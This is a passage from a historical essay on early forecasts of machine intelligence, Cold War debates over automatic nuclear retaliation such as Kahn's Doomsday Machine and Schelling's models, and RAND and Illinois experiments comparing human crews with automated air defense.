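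The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design early computers and advised RAND, gave a broader warning in *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955, when he was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. He discussed nuclear energy, automation and weather control, and argued that technology was outgrowing the space available for it, since the earth was finite and its nations were small. He rejected bans on particular kinds of research because he thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate. He believed safety could only be relative and would depend on day-to-day judgment. Unlike Good, he was writing about what people and governments would do with new powers, and his argument did not require a machine that could outthink them.

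### The RAND survey of 1964

These forecasts were the opinions of individuals, or in Licklider's case of one committee. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, tried to collect expert opinion more systematically. They used the Delphi method, a technique from RAND in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting, so nobody has to argue face to face with a famous colleague or defend an earlier answer in public.

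Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. In the first round, the automation panel suggested developments that might occur over the next 50 years. In the second, each member divided 100 points of probability among several periods for each development, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which that member gave the development an even chance of occurring. They then told the panel where most answers lay and asked members who disagreed for their reasons. In the fourth round, they shared those reasons and asked for new dates.

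About 150 people received invitations and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those, 35 were RAND staff and seven were RAND consultants. The 82 included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, one military officer, and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The automation panel was small, returning 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. The participation figures imply that 26 people took part at some point and only four answered every time.

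The panel was first asked to forecast "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The median answer was 2030, and at least a quarter of respondents said it would never happen. The science panel, which had the same item, agreed that it would not happen for decades, if ever. Gordon and Helmer then replaced the item with a machine that could "comprehend" standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median fell to 1995. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. They also passed on a minority's argument that such a machine would exist within 20 years because researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. The median fell again, to 1990, and the middle half of the answers lay between 1984 and 2000.

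Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how clearer wording could help a panel to agree. The second question was clearer, but it was also much less alarming. It concerned a machine that could match a very bright person on a test by scoring 150, rather than one that had overtaken everybody to become the most significant intelligence on earth. The makers of that more powerful machine would have to ask what it would do with its position. The rewording removed this issue from the survey, and the 35-year drop between the second and third rounds is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

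The respondents worried about automation mainly as a threat to jobs. Nearly all the panel thought unemployment from automation would be very serious. A third expected social upheaval, while the rest thought countermeasures would prevent the worst. They rated retraining and the creation of new kinds of work highest, and laws to keep machines out of household and service jobs lowest. One respondent dissented from the whole discussion, writing that levels of technology and employment were unrelated and that technical change was no faster than it had been for a century.

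Gordon and Helmer drew four warnings from the six panels, about war, the unequal distribution of resources, the social effects of automation and the misuse of genetic engineering. They feared that a highly automated economy would need only the ablest people, and that earning a living might become a privilege. None of the warnings concerned machines escaping human control, although the automation panel expected factories to be producing computers with "motivation" acquired through "education" by 1990 at the latest. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that some experts expected people to treat computers as colleagues instead of servants or slaves, but they did not ask what goals a computer with motivation might have.

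### The dates and what happened

Some of the median dates have now passed, and the table compares several of them with events up to 2026. The quartiles enclose the middle half of the answers.

| Development | Median | Quartiles | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion plant supplies electricity |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Machines of this ability arrived in the 2020s |
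| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Implants let some paralyzed people operate computers, but do not make anyone more intelligent |
| The same link (science panel) | 2020 | 1990–never | As above |
| International guarantee of a minimum income, paid for by automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 | No such agreement exists |

The median forecast for the IQ-test machine was 1990, more than 30 years too early, and three quarters of the panel had given such a machine an even chance by 2000 or sooner. Gordon and Helmer found that across the panels, when the median date was *x* years away, the quartiles ran on average from about ⅔*x* to 5⁄3*x* years away. For a median of 1990, this gives a range of roughly 1981 to 2007, so the panel agreed more closely than usual, and the machine came later than either range. Where they also asked for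 a date of 90 percent confidence, it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date of even chances. That would give about 2011 for the IQ-test machine, which was still too early.

Good's and Licklider's dates were also wrong. No ultraintelligent machine existed by 2000. Machines alone were not doing much of the military's thinking in 1980, and seven years earlier Firschein (1973), a systematic study of the field, still described machines as remote from human thought. The survey's procedure discarded its original median date of 2030 for machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. That date has not yet arrived, and it may turn out to be the best forecast of the group.

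The panel misjudged the order of some developments as well as some of the dates. It expected robots that could collect refuse and do housework first, then a machine that could score 150, and then newspapers printed at home by remote facsimile. Newspapers reached home computers in the 1990s, and machines that could answer hard written questions arrived before capable household robots. The panel placed centralized wiretapping last, later than 2024, although documents leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency was already intercepting communications in bulk. It also expected office automation to displace a quarter of the current workforce in the second half of the 1970s, but nothing on that scale happened.

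Experts on subjects with much better data also made large errors. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own look back at the survey, Bauman notes that respondents expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100, but it had almost done so about 80 years earlier. Forecasts of how people would use computers were sometimes much better. In *The Computer in Your Future*, Ware (1967) expected small, cheap, powerful computers that accepted ordinary language, and suggested that a broadband cable might bring voice, video and data into every home. He was less accurate about work, predicting constant retraining for everyone who did not retire before 1972.

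A survey like this one records what a particular group believed at a particular time and where its members disagreed, but agreement among them is only weak evidence that they were right. Between rounds, the automation panel's range of answers shrank to a median of 73 percent of its earlier width, but Gordon and Helmer had also reworded questions, and the panel had gained and lost members. Some people may also have moved toward the majority simply because it was the majority. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They also accepted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, and that no such study could reveal a breakthrough nobody had thought of.

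One panelist raised a different objection, which applies to any warning. If a forecast leads people to act, it may make itself false. Gordon and Helmer answered with a short piece of mathematics. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after forecasters announce a probability of *x*. Suppose that a war has a 40 percent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publicity leads to precautions, so that

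*f*(*x*) = 0.4 − 0.6*x*

Announcing a 40 percent chance would reduce the real chance to 16 percent, whereas announcing 25 percent would leave a real chance that matched the forecast. A forecaster can therefore allow for the effect of the announcement, but must know how people will react to it, which may be harder to predict than the event.

Secrecy also limited what the survey could cover about machines in war, because members of the weapons panel who knew about current projects could not discuss them and the others did not know what was under way. The panel expected battlefield computers and robot sentries, and Gordon and Helmer suggested that automatic decision-making in business might later help to direct combat. The war panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10 percent. Members thought such a war would probably escalate from a political crisis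 or a smaller war, and they gave only an 11 percent chance that it would start inadvertently. They rated highly better-protected command and control, and weapons that could survive an attack and respond after a delay. Both measures would give leaders more time to decide, but none of the panel's proposals addressed whether a machine should ever make the decision for them.

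## Strategic theory: should retaliation ever be automatic?

Several strategists, most of them connected with RAND, had already considered whether a machine should make that decision. They began from deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the enemy that he would suffer for it. The threat works only if he expects the other side to carry it out. He might hope that the president would hesitate, give in to a further threat, or die in the first minutes of the war. An automatic response would remove all these hopes because it would not depend on the president's decision or survival.

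Missiles also left leaders little time to order retaliation or reconsider it. According to National Security Archive (2019), a collection of declassified records on American launch policy, the radars the United States deployed in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator in November 1961 that this was enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch every bomber on alert and some of the Atlas missiles.

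### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the RAND strategist Herman Kahn took automatic retaliation to its limit. He imagined a $10 billion device, buried thousands of feet underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors all over the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Air Force Magazine later excerpted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

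Kahn did not want anyone to build the machine. He published another version of the argument in *Arms Control*, the fall 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, where he listed six properties that a deterrent should have and judged the machine on each.

| Property | Kahn's judgment of the machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything anyone could devise |
| Inexorable | Almost impossible to destroy first, simple enough to be sure of working, and free of human hesitation |
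| Persuasive | Even the most simple-minded enemy would understand it |
| Cheap | Probably cheap compared with existing weapons |
| Not prone to accidents | Less likely to go off by mistake than large, dispersed forces of missiles and bombers, but still too likely |
| Controllable | Unacceptable |

A military briefing that covered only the first five properties might make the machine look better than any alternative. Kahn rejected the machine because a buyer also has to ask what happens if deterrence fails. In that case it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene.

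A more reliable deterrent can be worse if its failure would kill far more people. Kahn put the world's population at three billion and thought the United States and its allies would reluctantly accept a risk of one or two hundred million deaths. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the machine has a 1 percent chance of failing to deter and would then kill everyone, while an ordinary force has a 5 percent chance of failing and would then kill at most 200 million. The expected toll is 30 million deaths for the machine and at most 10 million for the ordinary force. Kahn concluded that governments would seriously consider deterrents of "lower quality" if their failure would be less catastrophic.

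However, the machine in his example has two faults, since it acts without people and kills everyone. Kahn thought it would be unacceptable even if leaders could control it reliably, because no country would pay billions of dollars to give a few individuals such power over the world. A computer that launched only a few ordinary missiles would be just as automatic but far less destructive, so the objection to the number of deaths would be much weaker. To reject that system, one has to show that the computer would sometimes fire when it should not.

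Kahn also described a variant of the Doomsday Machine that he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer would follow world affairs, and the United States would publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing every act that would make the computer blow up the world. The Soviet Union would rush to publish its own code, and the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine. Even if only one side had a code, Kahn thought nobody could write rules clear enough to cover every provocation, so the first disagreement over their meaning would end the world. Wiener had raised much the same objection to training a machine on a scored war game.

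Kahn had worried that some overenthusiastic colonel would order a Doomsday Machine. He reported that in two years of briefings, senior officers and civilians rejected the idea almost without exception, but more than a few scientists and engineers found it attractive, and he called this disquieting. He thought neither superpower would build one, mainly because both had much to lose. He was less sure that a desperate or ambitious country would not build one a few decades later.

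He did see a serious argument for binding oneself in advance, which he called the "rationality of irrationality". In the game of "chicken", two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who makes it impossible for himself to swerve will win, provided the other driver sees this and can still swerve. If both drivers do this, both die. An automatic deterrent is the same kind of commitment and has the same weakness.

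### How fear of attack can feed on itself

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked at RAND, studied how fear could lead two sides to attack each other even when neither wants war. His 1958 paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may fire in self-defense because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Two countries with nuclear weapons are in the same position if striking first brings an advantage.

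Schelling wanted to know whether such fears would build on each other if both sides were rational. He gave peace a value of 1, simultaneous attack a value of 0, a successful surprise attack a value of *h*, and suffering one a value of −*h*. Each side also has some chance *P* of attacking when it should not, through madness, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know these chances. A country that waits can then expect (1 − *P*) − *hP*, where *P* is the other side's chance. A country that strikes can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as

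*P* < 1 − *h*

If *h* is 0.5 and *P* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4. If *P* rises to 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2, so the country attacks. The other side can work this out and attacks too.

In Schelling's analysis, the spiral disappeared. Either *P* is high enough by itself to make at least one side attack, or it is too low and neither does. Thinking about what the other side thinks does not change the outcome, provided both can see the same facts and remain calm.

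He got the spiral back by assuming that warning systems make mistakes. A country can instruct its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes them less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm, such as a flock of seagulls. When it feels more threatened, it will reasonably accept more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its enemy, who then has reason to do the same. Depending on the numbers, the two sides either settle at a higher level of danger or drive each other toward war, even if both act rationally.

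Both countries would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. In one version of the model, two equally dangerous countries would do better with no warning systems at all, as long as a successful surprise attack was worth less than peace. But an inspector could see a radar station but not its officers' instructions on how much evidence to require. Schelling therefore suggested that a country might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to strike by surprise.

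### How often an alarm would be real

The danger of responding automatically to a warning depends partly on how rare attacks are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack.

In a million days there would be about ten attacks, nearly all of which the detector would catch. There would also be about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that a particular alarm is real is

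(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

or just under 1 percent. A computer that launched missiles at every alarm would start about 100 wars by mistake for each attack it answered, and on average the first mistake would come in less than three years. The detector is good, but quiet days are so much more common than attacks that most alarms are still false.

Suppose a second detector, equally good and independent of the first, also reports an attack. The probability of a real attack then rises to about 91 percent. A few minutes spent checking could therefore be very valuable, though much less so if the same flock of geese can set off both detectors.

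In a crisis, an alarm is harder to dismiss. If the chance of attack on that day is 1 in 1,000 and the detector works as before, a single alarm has about a 50 percent chance of being real. If tension and unusual military activity also make false alarms ten times as common, that chance falls to 9 percent. An officer would have trouble knowing which figure was closer to the truth.

The right response also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Schelling's rule is to wait as long as the odds that the attack is real are lower than the harm from attacking by mistake divided by the harm from waiting by mistake. Suppose that launching on a false alarm does 100 units of harm, and that waiting through a real attack does 150 units more harm than launching would, because the attack would destroy the country's missiles and leave it at the enemy's mercy. If the alarm is as likely to be real as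 false, the expected harm is 50 from launching and 75 from waiting, so a calculating leader launches.

If most of the missiles could survive an attack, waiting might add only 20 units of loss if the alarm is real. The expected loss from waiting then falls to 10, and the same leader waits. On the quiet day, when the alarm has a 1 percent chance of being real, waiting is better with either force. Survivable weapons therefore matter most in a crisis, when the pressure to fire is greatest.

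### Weapons that can wait

Schelling made this case to a wider public in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). He argued that accidents do not cause wars, because somebody still has to decide to attack. Governments should therefore try to remove the pressure to decide quickly, as well as prevent accidents. A country whose weapons can survive an attack has time to find out what has happened. Its enemy knows this, so it has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait as well.

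For the same reason, he distinguished a force prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air may cause more crashes, but it may also make war less likely, because commanders would not fear losing the whole force on its runways.

Better warning and better protection can both keep an enemy from destroying a force by surprise, but Schelling pointed out that they compete for money and lead to different behavior. The commander of a force that depends on 15 minutes' warning faces a terrible choice whenever the alarm sounds, and might be "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as promptly as a computer. Schelling saw this as a reason to buy forces that did not need to act so promptly. He admitted that they might cost more and involve more weapons, which put him at odds with people who hoped to prevent accidental war by disarming.

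Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, had shown how difficult it was to build such a force in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). Deterring an attack required the ability to strike back after suffering one, though many people thought that a few bombs on each side would be enough to prevent war. Wohlstetter took a journalist's example of ten American bombers facing ten thousand Soviet missiles and calculated that, even in strong shelters at ten separate sites, a bomber's chance of surviving would be about one in a million.

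He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy its targets. No weapon was best at all six. Submarines were hard to find, for example, but an enemy might jam their communications or destroy the headquarters that sent their orders.

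A commander could send bombers toward the enemy on an uncertain warning, which saved them from destruction at their bases, and still call them back. Because missiles could not be reliably recalled, Wohlstetter concluded that leaders would need much clearer evidence before launching them, and that the decision would therefore take longer, even though missiles were supposed to be push-button weapons.

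Under the procedure called "fail-safe", and later "positive control", bomber crews returned to base unless they received an explicit order to attack. Wohlstetter compared this with sending them to attack unless they received an order to return. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 bombers take off under the second procedure and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the recall message. The chance that at least one continues to its target is about 5 percent for one false alarm and 63 percent over 20. Under positive control, a bomber with a broken radio turns back. In a real war, that bomber would not contribute to the attack, which Wohlstetter considered a small loss.

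Wiener's rule about purpose was meant for machines that nobody could stop in time. Positive control gave commanders longer to stop the bombers.

But even a recallable force could alarm the other side. On April 21, 1958, the Soviet delegate Arkady Sobolev asked the United Nations Security Council to imagine the United States and the Soviet Union both sending up bombers because of meteors on their radar screens. The two fleets might meet over the Arctic, and each would conclude that a real attack had begun. American officials replied that their bombers had made such flights only in planned exercises. Kahn, who quoted Sobolev at length, also feared that each side's precautions might confirm the other's suspicions. If one side launched its bombers to gain hours, the other might have only minutes to respond.

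### The case for faster or delegated response

Protecting weapons was expensive, and several officials thought a faster response could partly substitute for protection. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, said that infrared sensors might give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet missiles destroyed them. Bernard Schriever, the general who ran Air Force weapons development, later used the same argument to ask for warning satellites. According to a witness's later account in the National Security Archive collection, McNamara replied furiously that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

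McNamara's figure shows what his position could cost. If an enemy learns to destroy missiles in their silos, a country that refuses to launch on warning must keep buying more missiles or better protection. A country that might launch makes the attack less attractive without buying anything, and it may never have to carry out the threat. Harold Brown, a former secretary of the Air Force, made this argument in 1970, and the United States adopted a launch option later that decade. President Reagan signed a directive stating that the country did not rely irrevocably on this option but should leave Soviet planners uncertain. This policy provided some of the deterrent value of an automatic response while leaving the president free to wait.

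Under the policy, a president still had to decide within minutes, and a missile launched by mistake could not be recalled. The National Security Council's planning staff had raised that objection around 1960. In 1979 William Odom, a White House official, added that missiles launched under attack would hit "empty Soviet silos", in which case launching early would waste the missiles it was meant to save.

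Fast launching also does not help if the president is dead, so Eisenhower delegated some of his authority. According to the National Security Archive, he began in the mid-1950s with nuclear weapons for air defense and approved broader instructions by early 1959. Several top commanders could respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required a set procedure to confirm that a nuclear attack had occurred, and ordered the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled. Officials have kept much of the rest secret.

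Delegation answered the main argument for an automatic system, because killing the president would no longer prevent retaliation, and it kept human judgment in the decision. Its drawback was that more people could start a nuclear war, each with only part of the information. It was still a reasonable choice against an enemy who might destroy the capital without warning. Survivable missiles alone could not replace it, because a missile submarine does not deter an attack if nobody has the authority to order it to fire.

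### Rational enemies and working machines

Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence was "aimed at a rational enemy". He also admitted that alertness, dispersal and mobility, which protected a force against a calculated attack, made an unintended attack somewhat more likely. Schelling's first model assumes rationality too, and it also requires each government to know how likely the other is to attack for no good reason, which neither knew in the Cold War. His model of nervous people with guns may be closer to a real crisis, and in that model the fears do compound.

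Kahn put accidents at the top of his list of ways a war might start, although he thought them improbable. He said it would be hard to convince him that the risk was more than 1 in 10 a year, but that nobody could estimate it realistically. He considered even 1 in 100 unsatisfactory. A constant risk of 1 in 100 a year would mean about a 39 percent chance of at least one accidental war in 50 years.

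Herman Kahn was more confident about the Doomsday Machine's reliability than he had reason to be. He argued that so simple a system would have few points of failure, and that its builders could guard each one. But he mentioned coding errors only in passing, and nobody could fully test the machine. Later studies of real false alarms and weapon locks gave analysts better evidence about how such systems fail.

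The case for waiting also depends on the untested assumption that the officers on duty will use the extra minutes to find the mistake. They might instead talk each other into believing the alarm. Schelling and Wohlstetter offered no measurements of how crews behave when the screen shows a possible attack. RAND's psychologists had been collecting such measurements in their air defense laboratory since the early 1950s.

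## Laboratory experiments on people and automatic air defense

From 1952, RAND ran crews through simulated air raids and measured how many aircraft they could handle. From 1956, the University of Illinois ran simulated air battles in which a computer decided which fighter should attack which bomber. Both laboratories studied the routine task of tracking many aircraft at once and sending fighters after the right ones. Neither tested whether a crew would disbelieve a false warning of nuclear attack.

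### What psychologists expected in 1951

Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, led the best-known attempt to say in advance which parts of such a task suit people and which suit machines, a choice called function allocation. Ten psychologists wrote the study, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), and the Air Navigation Development Board, a government body that planned equipment for air traffic control, paid for it. The study is about air traffic rather than weapons, but a traffic controller also has to follow many aircraft and direct their pilots by radio.

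The psychologists described four possible systems. In the first, machines would do everything. In the second, people would monitor the machines and take over if they broke down. In the third, people would perform only a few critical tasks, such as planning and judging, and semi-automatic equipment would do the rest. In the fourth, people would stay in charge and use computers and better displays as aids. To help planners choose, the psychologists compared people with the machines of their day.

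| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognizing patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and changing procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
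| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Measurements supported some of these entries. In one flight test, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin doing so, far longer than an automatic pilot would need.

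Fitts and his colleagues had much weaker support for other statements. They suggested that people might cope with overload better than machines, because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely during disasters. People with experience of such disasters thought that human operators would have put at least some calls through, but nobody had compared the two. The psychologists admitted that part of what they wrote was "little better than informed opinions", and that they could not foresee what engineers would build.

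The psychologists advised most firmly against the second system, in which people watch an automatic machine. Citing studies by the psychologist N. H. Mackworth, they wrote that people on long, quiet watches become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. When the machine fails, such a person has to take over a situation he has not been following. They therefore wanted machines to monitor people instead and block dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. The same boredom is a problem for Wiener's remedy of an expert critic, who may judge poorly after hours with nothing to do.

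Even this advice was a hypothesis. Morris Viteles, chair of the committee that submitted the study, wrote in the foreword that readers might dispute it and that experiments could settle the matter. Fitts and colleagues conceded that men successfully monitored electrical substations, and put the question first in their own research program.

To test such a judgment by measurement, an experimenter would have to give people and a machine the same task under the same load and score both in the same way. The psychologists also recommended raising the load until the system broke down. A test that stopped too early could favor a system that does slightly better in light traffic but collapses in heavy traffic over one that would still handle some of the aircraft.

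### Forty men and a simulated raid

RAND's interest in the subject began with a gap in its forecasts of how well weapon systems would perform. Its analysts usually allowed for human operators with a "degradation factor", which treated people only as a source of losses. In August 1950 John Kennedy, a psychologist advising RAND, argued for studying people and equipment together. RAND set up the Systems Research Laboratory the following year. Its early staff were the psychologists Kennedy, W. C. Biel and Robert Chapman, and the mathematician Allen Newell, who later helped found artificial intelligence research.

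RAND's System Research Laboratory ran four experiments between 1952 and 1954. *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) describes their basic design. Each experiment involved about forty men and lasted six weeks. The staff simulated part of the air defense network in real time, with one man in the laboratory for each man in a real crew. A computer prepared the incoming information in advance. When a fighter reached a bomber, the staff worked out by hand what happened next. They also used some stagecraft and tried to reproduce the habits and atmosphere of a real station.

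The staff then made the raids harder in stages, told the crew how its results compared with its goal, and left the men to work out for themselves how to change their way of working. This applied the gunner's feedback loop to a whole organization.

According to Chapman, the crews learned "surprisingly well" and increased the load they could handle severalfold. They learned to tell which information was important and to take shortcuts in processing it.

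A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce such a large gain without anyone working faster. Suppose 100 aircraft appear on the radar, 20 of them matter, and a new crew spends one minute on each. That takes 100 minutes. An experienced crew needs ten seconds to see that an aircraft does not matter, and has found a shortcut that reduces the work on each of the others to 40 seconds. Now the whole job takes

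80 × 10 + 20 × 40 = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes, so the crew could handle almost four times as many aircraft.

This is good evidence against treating people only as a source of loss. It also fits the 1951 list, in which people had the advantage in judgment and in changing procedures. It cannot show that people were better than a machine, because no machine did the same job.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Chapman credited practice under realistic conditions and knowledge of results. He described no crew that practiced without learning its results, so his account does not show how much each contributed. The four experiments were also not exact repetitions of one test. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (Chapman, Kennedy and colleagues, 1959) presents the work as a search, including the researchers' mistakes and changes of method.

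A crew that learns to look less closely at certain kinds of aircraft becomes more likely to miss an attack. The officers in Schelling's model accept the same risk when they demand stronger evidence, but the crew may not notice that it is doing so. In the laboratory, the people who had written the raids knew which aircraft were dangerous and could correct the crew the same day. A real station might not discover its mistake until an attack came, perhaps years later.

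RAND's crews, like the learning machine in Wiener's war game, could practice only on invented battles. They learned to disregard whatever the exercise's designers had made harmless, which would be safe only if an enemy attacked as the designers expected.

### From experiment to training program

The Air Defense Command cared more about the crews' improvement than about the theory, and it asked RAND for a training program. According to Chapman, Kennedy and colleagues, the program, which the System Development Corporation carried on, was based on principles from the experiments. A crew trained as a unit, faced realistic raids and then learned how it had done. Crews in SAGE also trained this way. The method needed little invention but a lot of material. A small laboratory staff could prepare exercises for one crew at a time, but a program for the whole command had to produce them in quantity,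 which helps to explain why the contracts grew so quickly.

Chapman acknowledged that the laboratory's simulated raids could not respond to what the crew did, because they were prepared in advance. He thought this was acceptable for air defense, since the crew's actions had little effect on the problems it would face. A fixed script would not work for other subjects, such as supplying the Air Force with spare parts, where each decision changed the next problem.

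He probably judged air defense too favorably, because a bomber force that loses half its aircraft on one route may change its route or tactics.

Chapman, Kennedy and their coauthors also concluded more broadly that complex systems could reach the desired performance "only through designing and managing them for operational flexibility". Their experiments with four crews had shown that flexibility helped, but showing that it was necessary required a comparison with a rigid system, which a laboratory in Illinois was building.

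### A computer that assigned the fighters

Some engineers on the University of Illinois faculty had been considering how to make control systems less vulnerable to the failure of single parts. They had concluded that duplicate parts would help only if some device could decide how to use them. A computer could do this, so they tried one on the control of military aircraft. In 1953 A. T. Nordsieck proposed an air defense system for ships that would track aircraft automatically. He expected it to produce so much accurate data that control would have to be automated too.

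Murray (1957), in *Evaluation of the ICON I (JNS) Control Program*, describes Cornfield, the research model that followed. Two radar sites sent their reports to a special-purpose computer, which turned them into tracks. The tracks went simultaneously to screens for people to look at and to ILLIAC, the university's general-purpose computer, which had a memory of only 1,024 words. In the summer of 1955, J. N. Snyder and L. D. Fosdick wrote the program, later called ICON I, that let ILLIAC rate the threat from each aircraft, choose a weapon to send against it and calculate steering instructions.

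To choose a weapon, the program found the best one of each type, such as a fighter already in the air, a plane on a carrier's deck or a missile. It then compared them using a figure based on each weapon's distance from the intruder, multiplied by a weight for its type. With one of Murray's settings, a fighter in the air counted as equal to a plane on deck when it was 1.1 times as far from the intruder. If the plane on deck was 140 miles away, the program would choose the fighter over it only if the fighter was less than 154 miles away.

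People chose these weights and, unlike Samuel's checkers program, ICON I never changed them. Murray thought ICON I's behavior was so simple that an analyst could predict every decision and evaluate the program on paper, but he added that trials with the real equipment often revealed traits that an analyst might miss on paper.

The program still relied on people during a battle. The computer could not detect when a fighter missed its target. The pilot had to tell the controllers, who changed the fighter's status by hand and raised the intruder's threat rating so that the computer would assign another weapon.

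Murray found it harder to say whether the program's tactics were any good. The number of bombers shot down also depended on the weapons, on how well people and equipment carried out their orders, and on luck. Designing a fair test required some idea of what good tactics were, and if the engineers had known that in detail, they could have written it straight into the program. Instead, they had to write a program, test it, notice what looked wrong and write a better one. Murray wrote that experienced tacticians were rarely available to help, but he was optimistic because he regarded tactics as an application of game theory for which even a layman might have some talent. So the standard for both the program and its test was the engineers' own idea of a well-fought battle.

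### ARTFUL and its small sample

In 1958 the Illinois laboratory made the comparison proposed in the 1951 list. Its ARTFUL experiment (report R-104) tested Cornfield with varying degrees of human intervention. In *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System*, Sinaiko and Shpiner (1960) report that performance was generally very good whether the system was fully automatic or people intervened.

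ARTFUL's test was too easy to show whether people were necessary, because it left them very little to improve. Its heaviest script contained only 22 raids, ten of which would reach the defended area if nobody stopped them. When Sinaiko and Shpiner used the same script two years later, they classed it as their light load.

The samples were also small. ARTFUL rested on the assumption that four runs under each condition were enough. In the 1960 experiment, the number of raids getting through varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.76. If ARTFUL's runs varied as much, and the laboratory compared four runs with people to four without, the averages would have had to differ by about

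2.45 × 0.76 × √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 1.3 raids

before a conventional statistical test could detect the difference. The factor 2.45 is the usual threshold for groups of this size. Yet in 1960, against the same script, the automatic system let through less than one raid per run on average. Even perfect operators could not have improved on that average by 1.3. By this measure, ARTFUL might have caught people doing serious harm, but it had little chance of catching them doing good.

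Sinaiko and Shpiner checked the four-run assumption only for the automatic system, and found that four runs gave much the same averages as ten. They warned against extending this result to people, whose performance would vary more because of learning, boredom, fatigue and motivation. They had no data on how many runs a crew would need, so the laboratory published its comparison of people and machine without knowing whether the sample was large enough for the people.

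A second experiment, CAREFUL, which the laboratory reported in R-115, rested on the same assumption. It used two loads, the heavier of which was far more demanding than anything in ARTFUL, with 60 raids in half an hour, all aimed at the defended area. Sinaiko and Shpiner do not repeat CAREFUL's findings, but they reran its heavier script with only the computer in control.

### The automatic system on its own

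For the 1960 report, the laboratory barred all manual intervention and used a newer program, ICON II. The task was to defend an area 20 miles across with three to six simulated fighters. In the main experiment, Sinaiko and Shpiner varied the number of fighters, the number of raids and where the fighters waited, and ran every combination four times, for a total of 96 runs.

| Load | Raids | Raids heading for the defended area | Shot down with three fighters | Shot down with six fighters |
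|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 22 | 10 | 68% | 91% |
| Moderate | 29 | 13 | 62% | 87% |
| Heavy | 37 | 17 | 57% | 85% |

Between the light and heavy loads, the proportion of raids shot down fell by 11 percentage points with three fighters, but by only six points with six fighters. The percentages make the defense look worse than it was, because more than half the raids were not heading for the defended area. With six fighters, no raid reached that area under any of the three loads.

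Keeping one fighter in reserve directly over the center, and using it only against raids that came close, reduced the average number of raids shot down per run from 23.3 to 21.6. It also reduced the average number that reached the defended area from 1.19 to 0.39. A commander who judged the program by its kills would therefore have chosen the arrangement that let three times as many raids through. Wiener's predictor had shown the same kind of mismatch between measures on its second test flight.

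The distance at which fighters shot down their targets was also misleading. A greater distance is normally better, but with only three fighters, the average rose from 29 to 36 miles as the load increased, which was a sign that the defense was overstretched. Sinaiko and Shpiner thought the fighters had probably flown far out and never been free long enough to return to their stations.

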